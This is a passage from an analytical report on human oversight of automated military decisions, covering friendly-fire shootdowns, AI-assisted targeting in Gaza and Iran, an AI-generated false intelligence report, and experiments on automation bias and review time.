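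On an Aegis ship, the captain approves rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, for how the system treats particular kinds of track. These rules can allow automatic firing, but the captain can also keep every launch under human control. On Vincennes, the missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order, an operator pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key. The crew could have stopped at any of these steps, but nobody used them to check the altitude, so they produced no new reason to stop. Patriot crews in 2003 had fewer such steps and more encouragement to accept the machine's classification.

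After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, a change that would need new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode IV identification and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It expected MEADS, a planned successor with three radars per battery and links to other systems, to provide better connections and fully replace Patriot by about 2015. The United States later withdrew from MEADS and pursued those links through a separate command network.

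Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and that it make the transponder equipment follow the aircraft an operator selects. He also wanted training exercises with simulated airliners among the attackers, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting.

CSET acknowledges that better practice does not prevent every mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the American ships. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had mistaken the jet, which was set up as a refuelling aircraft, for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two crew members at first thought the interceptor was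 heading for a Houthi target, then saw it turn towards them. Both survived.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the findings of the Navy's 152-page investigation as a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, which means sailors objecting firmly enough to be heard when they think a decision is wrong. On Vincennes, one officer had stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

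### Who was right, and whom the crew could ask

| Case | What the crew had in front of it | Where the mistake arose | Who else might have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct altitude and civilian code on small readouts | The crew's F-14 label and reports of a descent | USS Sides |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A missile symbol and no identification reply | The software's classification | Battalion headquarters, through a radio relay |
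| Flight PS752 | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | The crew's alignment of the vehicle | The coordination centre |
| Gettysburg | A friendly jet identified as a cruise missile | The ship's identification | The rest of the carrier group |

Telling crews to trust their machines more, or less, would not have prevented all of these shootdowns. The officers on the Vincennes needed to believe the console over their colleagues, while the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to doubt theirs. Even if the Iranian operator had distrusted his screen, he would not have known where the airliner had come from unless he had checked the vehicle's alignment or had a list of departures.

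Extra time would have helped some crews more than others. The crew that fired on the Tornado could have gained evidence by waiting, because the aircraft's path was about to change. Rogers knew of the possible threat for nearly four minutes but spent most of that time on the gunboats. His adviser needed only a second or two to read the altitude, and another minute might not have made him look. The Iranian unit had hours to find its error, and its operator then waited 20 seconds for an answer.

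The crew of Vincennes consulted headquarters, but headquarters had only the ship's own mistaken report. Sides had a separate radar, a calmer control room and a different view of the aircraft, and its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

These cases make crew errors look more common than they are, because a crew that correctly holds fire rarely prompts an investigation. For example, the decision on Sides is on record only because Vincennes fired.

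## What happens when software proposes targets faster than people can check them?

Software can lengthen a list of proposed air strike targets much faster than an army can train people to check it. The time officers have to check each target depends mainly on how many targets commanders want and how many reviewers they assign. Their deadline is usually not set by an incoming missile, as it can be for a ship's captain who has to judge a single aircraft while under attack.

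### How a target reaches the reviewer

A targeting system first merges data. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, draws on satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports. Software of this kind typically links reports about the same building, vehicle or person into one record, compares the record with known military targets and gives it a score.

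The software can nominate new targets, or rank those already on the list by military value or by how soon they might move. A ranking mistake may send aircraft to a less important target first, while a nomination mistake can put a civilian on the list.

Some systems now also use the kind of language model behind chatbots. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may be compatible, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it.

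Little is public about what the reviewer sees. The host of a Carnegie Endowment interview about Project Maven introduced it by asking what the main AI systems in use do, and said "the government won't tell you". A reviewer might plausibly see a point on a map, a picture, a category such as "command post", a score and a line of explanation. The date of the picture, or the reason somebody first classed the building as military, could be several clicks away or missing.

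A correct identification does not determine whether to strike. Summers explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser asks "should we?" A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need. People are most likely to have information the software lacks when they answer the policy adviser's question, but they need more than a glance at a score to answer it.

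### Minutes per target

If software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 reviewers work without a break, they have 28,800 minutes between them (20 × 24 × 60), or 28.8 minutes of review time per target. If two reviewers must examine each target separately, each has 14.4 minutes per target.

The assumption that 20 reviewers work for 24 hours is generous, because nobody can concentrate that long. If each works an eight-hour shift, the time falls to 9.6 minutes per target, or 4.8 minutes per reviewer if two people check each target. Giving every target an hour with one reviewer would take 125 people on eight-hour shifts.

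If the software proposes 60 targets an hour and each of the 20 reviewers needs half an hour per target, they can clear only 40 an hour, and 480 targets will be waiting after a day. The commander can find ten more reviewers, leave some targets alone, or shorten each check to twenty minutes. Shortening the checks is the easiest choice and the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the records will still show that a person approved every target.

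But the number of strikes in a day does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. Staff can examine a fixed site months before a war and attack it in the first hour. They have much less opportunity to examine a person who moves around, or a target that the software found that morning.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender. They said the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked up to 37,000 of them. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes the alleged role of staff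 as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the military has not published its review records, so outsiders cannot establish how long a typical check took.

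If the officers were right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about 20 seconds each. At 28.8 minutes each, the review would have taken 17,760 hours. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people on the list were wrongly marked, though a rate measured on a sample may not hold for the full list.

Spending longer confirming that a target was male would have achieved little. That check can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but the officers said that Lavender also sometimes mistook police and civil defence workers for fighters, and the check cannot catch that error.

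Later reporting has put more weight on the confidence level that commanders accepted than on the seconds spent on review. One of the officers had already told +972 that the number of targets depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. In an invented example, a system with a high bar marks 10,000 people and is wrong about 5% of them, or 500. With a lower bar, it marks 30,000 and is wrong about 15%, or 4,500. Lowering the bar triples the list and multiplies the mistakes by nine. The 4,000 extra mistakes are on the list before any reviewer sees a name, and the same reviewers have a third of the time for each name.

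### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, revised down from 168. Airwars reports at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number at three.

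As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

Keating writes that outdated data in Maven was the likely cause. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on missiles and other countries. That may help explain why nobody had corrected an old record.

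ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports, however, that the Pentagon had received a warning about inaccurate data before the strike, and that investigators found an analyst's remark that nobody had taken into account. If this is right, a person supplied the missing context, but it never reached the people who approved the target.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This is consistent with an outdated record, because the planners could have chosen the building in the mistaken belief that it was military. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same view about other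 strikes (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The role of AI is less clear than the role of bad data. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Keating, citing Bloomberg, describes the school as one of 1,000 targets American forces struck on the first day in a barrage that Maven made possible. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But a recommendation could mean that the software identified the building as a target, or that it moved an old entry up a list that people had written years earlier. The software would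 have made the original mistake only in the first case.

The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The Pentagon began an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July it had released no results, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that it had also delayed a related intelligence review. The findings were still unpublished in late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish what the human saw or how long they looked at it.

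On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. Later that month, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had tightened its targeting procedures and was making more use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating writes that Palantir upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

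Whether the upgrade would have saved the school depends on what the software compares. If it compares old entries with recent satellite pictures, or flags records that nobody has updated for years, it could check every target on the list for this kind of mistake, which tired reviewers could not do. If it only rechecks the same file, it will probably reach the same answer.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

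People can also fail to check a single document properly. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the American military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in their CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

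*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the account CNN reported. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. One source said the false report "almost started a war".

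A human check therefore worked, but ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that officials looked more closely only shortly before the planned boarding. The check succeeded because they examined the material behind the report. However many earlier readers had accepted the same report, their agreement added no evidence about the cargo.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's destination either. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what made officials look again. The episode is mildly reassuring if their procedure required the second look, but much less so if it happened because one officer was curious.

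Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in a claim and harder to see its source. The format probably made this worse, since readers associate a standard report with the usual checks. Schuler adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

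### Too little time, or the same bad data

More time helps only with mistakes that a reviewer can find. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. For 30 of them, the file contains a clue, such as a photograph that does not match the coordinates. The other 20 are buildings that stopped being military after the file's last entry, so nothing in the file shows the change. A reviewer takes ten minutes on average to find a clue and, until they find it, has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. These figures are invented.

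| Time per target | Mistakes with a clue in the file, still on the list | Outdated records still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 29 | 20 |
| 4.8 minutes | 19 | 20 |
| 14.4 minutes | 7 | 20 |
| 28.8 minutes | 2 | 20 |

Increasing the review time from 20 seconds to 28.8 minutes removes 27 of the 50 mistakes. Doubling the time again would remove one or two more, but no amount of reading would remove the last 20. A second reviewer with the same file would not catch those either. Someone has to bring in new information, such as this week's satellite picture, a public map or a call to an analyst who knows the town.

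On the public evidence, Minab looks like a case of bad data. Nobody has shown that the reviewer was rushed, and a careful officer with an hour and the same outdated file might still have approved the target. By the officers' account of Lavender, reviewers spent very little time on each check and checked the wrong thing. In the ship case, the evidence that exposed the mistake was available, but nobody used it until the operation was under way.

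Short review times and outdated data make each other worse. A reviewer with 20 seconds cannot order a new photograph or telephone anyone, so they can nearly always check a target only against the existing file. An outdated record does no harm until it is used, but a system that can put 1,000 targets into a single day's attack will use many more of these records before anyone corrects them than a slower one would.

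### Using speed to make time for review

Summers describes the appeal of AI in targeting as speed and scale. Striking many targets on the first day may destroy missiles before an enemy can launch or hide them, which can save lives on the attacker's side. Another military argument for AI is that if software does the slow work of searching and sorting, the same staff can spend more of their day checking targets.

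Suppose the 20 people from the earlier example also have to assemble the files, and they handle 100 targets a day. They have 288 minutes for each target. Assembling a file by hand takes 240 minutes, which leaves 48 for checking it. Software then cuts the assembly time to 24 minutes.

| Targets a day | Assembling each file | Left for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 100, by hand | 240 minutes | 48 minutes |
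| 100, with software | 24 minutes | 264 minutes |
| 400, with software | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1,000, with software | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

The argument is sound but incomplete. With these invented figures, commanders could attack four times as many targets without shortening any check, or attack the same number and make each check more than five times as long. Reviewers lose the benefit only if commanders add more targets than the saved time can cover. The software doesn't force them to do this, but a staff whose superiors judge it by the number of targets it produces, as one source described in Gaza, will probably move towards the figures in the bottom row.

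Summers accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it rather than abandon it. Allied governments would agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and would use the same technology to improve checks as well as speed up attacks. This seems better than slowing everything down, because software that finds old records or conflicting evidence could make a ten-minute check more useful than an hour with a paper file.

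There is little evidence so far that faster targeting has brought more careful targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), disputes advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not show that the software caused them, since more strikes or looser rules could have the same effect, and Washington loosened its rules for Somalia in 2017. Review records would provide better evidence by showing how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, how long they took, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong.

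## Do operators notice when the machine is wrong?

A reviewer with enough time and good data can still accept a false alarm, because the machine's answer changes how people look at the evidence. People who argue for human review assume that the reviewer will use their own knowledge rather than simply defer to the machine. Psychologists have tested this assumption mostly on students, in simulated control rooms and surveys. In one such experiment, software misdiagnosed a fault, and nearly half the participants accepted its diagnosis. Almost everyone who worked without the software diagnosed the fault correctly.

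### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Fitts and his colleagues argued in 1951, on little evidence, that people are bad at monitoring automatic systems, and experiments support this claim. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. She adds that making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

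Rare mistakes are also hard to learn from. A National Academies presentation points out that the typical user never meets a failure that affects 0.1% of cases. If software misclassifies one object in 1,000, an officer who handles 200 objects during a posting has an 82% chance of never seeing a mistake. That officer has real evidence that the software is good, but the evidence doesn't show what a failure would look like. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect trust more strongly than successes do, but a failure lowers trust only if the operator recognises it.

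Operators who only monitor also lose the knowledge they would need to take over. Bainbridge explains that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the system, and those who ran industrial plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An air-defence operator judging a sudden alarm may have less than a minute. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have. A radar operator who has only ever worked with icons may not notice that one does not fit the raw echoes, as someone who learned to read echoes might.

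If a computer decides faster and from more data than a person can handle, even an alert and skilled operator cannot check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where engineers had brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

### Accepting wrong advice and missing silent failures

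Operators make an error of commission when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation, such as by firing at an airliner labelled as a missile. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, as when the software discards a real missile as clutter and the crew does not look for itself. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links wrong advice with automation bias, and missing advice with complacency, meaning too little monitoring.

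Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, produced both kinds of error in the same people. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They had practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session the day before, and the experimenters had warned them that the software could fail. The software reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students whose software had worked perfectly in training, 80% missed that fault too. Later the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair.

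Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for the others. But students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other, so a crew that questions alarms well may be no better at noticing that an alarm is missing. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

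*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes a larger experiment with a newer version of the simulator. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 participants who had its help accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without it diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 people who accepted the mistake, 11 had opened every reading they needed to expose it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the people who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit. The researchers suggest that the 11 looked at the readings without taking them in, but they considered the evidence inconclusive and ran a second experiment to investigate. If they are right, requiring officers to open the sensor data before approving a strike would not ensure a real check, and the computer's records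 would show a complete review even if an officer had not taken the data in.

Participants who had the software still made fewer mistakes in total than those working by hand, even counting the fault it misdiagnosed. They diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. The software is therefore worth using if all mistakes are about equally serious, but not if its rare failure is a false report of a nuclear attack.

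In the experiment, one group used software that both diagnosed and repaired faults. After two hours with it, these participants were slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand than at the start, while the groups who had kept doing part of that work themselves had improved. All the groups could still diagnose faults as well as before.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested advice-taking in a military task with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

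In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

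That may be right, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, since about half the advice was correct. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could reliably check the advice against the picture. The curve is therefore better evidence of who takes advice than of who fails to notice that it is wrong.

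In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
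|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled rate of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of error rates differ because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which should give about 524 rounds with advice. The 516 analysed must therefore include nearly all of these, including rounds where the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in about half the rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds, or 7.8%, and the civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18%. These rates are close to the modelled ones, which also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in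 AI.

Even the higher rates understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), about 10% of the cadets and 35% of the civilians who first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. These are rough estimates, since the test rounds were harder than practice.

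The "algorithm aversion" figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and they count 229 of these (89%) as aversion. These could all be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89% of those rounds. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets identified the aircraft correctly, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The same applies to the civilians.

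Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and about equally common in both groups, but the published counts do not support either conclusion.

Other evidence suggests that aversion to automation is real. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research showing that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and react strongly to its errors.

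There is better evidence that cadets and civilians differed in following wrong advice, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI education may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. Comparing cadets with and without the AI training would be a better test.

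The advice also had nearly the same effect when cadets were told it came from a human analyst. They responded much more to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested one. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

### An AI warning in a nuclear crisis

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment with 113 participants in which wrong advice led people to order a simulated nuclear strike. The experiment was his undergraduate thesis at Brown University, according to a profile by IAPS, where he became a fellow.

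Each participant read descriptions of five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

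Two of the three groups also received risk assessments based on the same indicators. Participants believed the assessments came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga had manipulated them. For one group, the assessments of the first four crises were all reasonable. The other group saw the AI fail once, when it gave a very high risk for a clearly harmless crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

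| Group | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI had been reliable | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI had failed once | 9.1% |

With 113 participants, these percentages can only mean 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The difference between the first two groups is statistically significant, but it depends on about eight people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than threefold. Participants generally ordered a strike once they thought a North Korean launch was more than about 61% likely, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% would have been above that threshold.

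Burga acknowledges that 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, 7% knew about nuclear security and 9% had a military affiliation. He also notes that no group received the same bad assessment from a human expert, so he cannot tell whether people deferred to the AI specifically or would have deferred to any credible adviser. The West Point results make the second explanation plausible.

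The decision also differs from one made in a real early-warning alert, because no sensor had reported a launch when the participants had to decide whether to attack. Burga's experiment is therefore more relevant to leaders who use AI to predict an enemy's intentions during a crisis than to warning crews.

### Practising with a machine that fails

The group that had seen the AI fail behaved almost exactly like the group without AI. Burga concludes that the simulated failure protected them against automation bias, and recommends using such failures to train nuclear operators. His participants may have learned to examine the AI's advice, but the result would look the same if they had started ignoring it. The difference matters because officers who ignore a warning system after one failure will also ignore it when it is right. An experiment could test which happened by including a crisis in which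 the AI correctly warns of an attack that most people miss.

Training with failures may help only with the kind of failure trainees have seen. In the spacecraft experiment, half the students had met two unreported faults during training. Only 18% of them missed the first unreported fault in the test, compared with 80% of the other students. But both groups were about equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who were given wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely while the alarm was silent. A missile-warning crew would therefore need to practise with both false alarms and missed attacks. Burga's participants had the easiest case, because the failure they had seen closely resembled the one in the test.

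Students also learned from a single failure during the test. Among those whose software had been perfect in training, 80% missed the first unreported fault and 22% missed the second. An air-defence crew could learn the same lesson on duty, but might shoot down an airliner in the process.

A verbal warning is not enough, since all the students in the spacecraft experiments had received one. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Simulated failures offer slightly more hope. In experiments, they reduced some errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

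Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. She suggested using simulators to present rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, such as the stray twos on the warning displays in June 1980, so she also wanted operators to practise general methods of solving problems.

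### From students to crews on alert

Burga sees reasons why automation bias might be weaker or stronger in a real nuclear crisis than in his study. The stakes would make people work harder, and senior decision-makers may be more careful or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than his participants were. But decision-makers would also be under more stress and have far more information to absorb, and they might have worked with the AI successfully for years, whereas his participants had seen it only four times before the test.

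That last difference probably matters a lot. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft task the AI was wrong about half the time, and participants had no long record of success to rely on. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore a poor estimate for officers whose software has been right for two years.

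Radiologists doing their ordinary job provide better evidence about experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience protected the radiologists only partly. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and real products may be wrong less often.

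Accidents are harder to classify than answers in an experiment. The Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado fits the description of automation bias. In the Vincennes disaster, Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the captain's adviser trusted his colleagues' reports without checking his console, which is different from distrusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless give the disaster as an example of algorithm aversion, because they say Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its conclusion.

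The American officers who rejected the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980 had constant practice, which most of these experimental participants lacked. They held about seven routine conferences a day, so they were used to judging uncertain sensor reports. If AI now removes most false tracks before anyone sees them, their successors will handle fewer alarms and get much less practice in recognising a false one. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

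## How long does a person need to check an alarm?

An officer who rarely sees false alarms will probably need longer to recognise one. The time also depends on how sure the officer wants to be before answering, and on whether the evidence is already on the screen or has to come from someone else.

### Why hurrying causes mistakes

People who answer faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Evidence-accumulation models explain it by supposing that a person takes in evidence a piece at a time, keeps a running total, and answers when one side is far enough ahead. On this account, someone in a hurry makes more mistakes because they answer when the lead is smaller.

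Suppose an officer gets a new piece of evidence about an alarm every five seconds, and each piece is right three times out of four. The officer starts undecided and answers once one side leads by a chosen number of pieces, k. Each piece in that lead multiplies the odds of being right by three, so the chance of a wrong answer is 1 / (1 + 3^k).

| Lead the officer waits for | Average time | Wrong answers |
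|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 25% |
| 2 | 16 seconds | 10% |
| 3 | 28 seconds | 3.6% |
| 4 | 39 seconds | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 0.4% |

The early seconds of a check help much more than the later ones. But these are averages, and a check can take much longer when the evidence conflicts. An officer who waits for a lead of three would still be undecided after 30 seconds in almost a third of cases. If time runs out then, the officer has to guess or go with whichever side is ahead.

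When an alarm is false, trusting the machine does far more harm if the officer has little time to check. An officer who counts the machine's verdict as two pieces of evidence for a real attack starts out 90% sure, which is reasonable if nine in ten such alarms are real. If the officer answers at a lead of three, counting the machine's two pieces, this trust raises the chance of accepting a false alarm from 3.6% to 33%. At a lead of five the chance is only 3.7%, but the check takes 66 seconds on average.

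The model also assumes that every piece of evidence is new. An officer who looks at one unchanging icon for a minute learns nothing after the first glance, but may feel more certain.

### The parts of a check

In a real check, an officer spends much of the time on tasks other than weighing evidence. They have to notice the alarm, work out what is happening around it, find evidence that did not come from the alarm, compare that evidence with the alarm, and then decide or consult someone.

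| Part of the check | What practice can do | What else sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | Shorten it | Other alarms, noise and tasks |
| Regaining awareness of the situation | Shorten it | How closely the officer was following events beforehand |
| Finding other evidence | Teach the officer where to look | When another sensor can detect the object, and whether anyone answers |
| Comparing it with the alarm | Shorten it considerably | Whether both sources use the same times, places and labels |
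| Deciding or consulting | Make the procedure familiar | Whether the other people are available |

The time needed to check an alarm varied widely in past accidents and false alarms. Reading the aircraft's altitude on USS Vincennes would have taken a second or two. NORAD needed about three minutes on 3 June 1980 to report that no sensor had detected anything, while the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 got no answer.

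Practice helps most with the parts an officer does alone. Suppose a check takes two minutes: 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 25 to regain awareness, 60 to get an answer from another radar station, 10 to compare and 20 to decide. If practice halves everything except the wait for the other station, the check still takes 90 seconds. A data link that puts the other station's track on the same screen within 5 seconds would cut the original check to 65 seconds. With both improvements, it would take 35 seconds. That is short enough for a slow sea-skimming missile, which gives a ship's crew about a minute, but not for a fast one, which gives them 10 to 15 seconds.

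### Experts who recognise a situation in seconds

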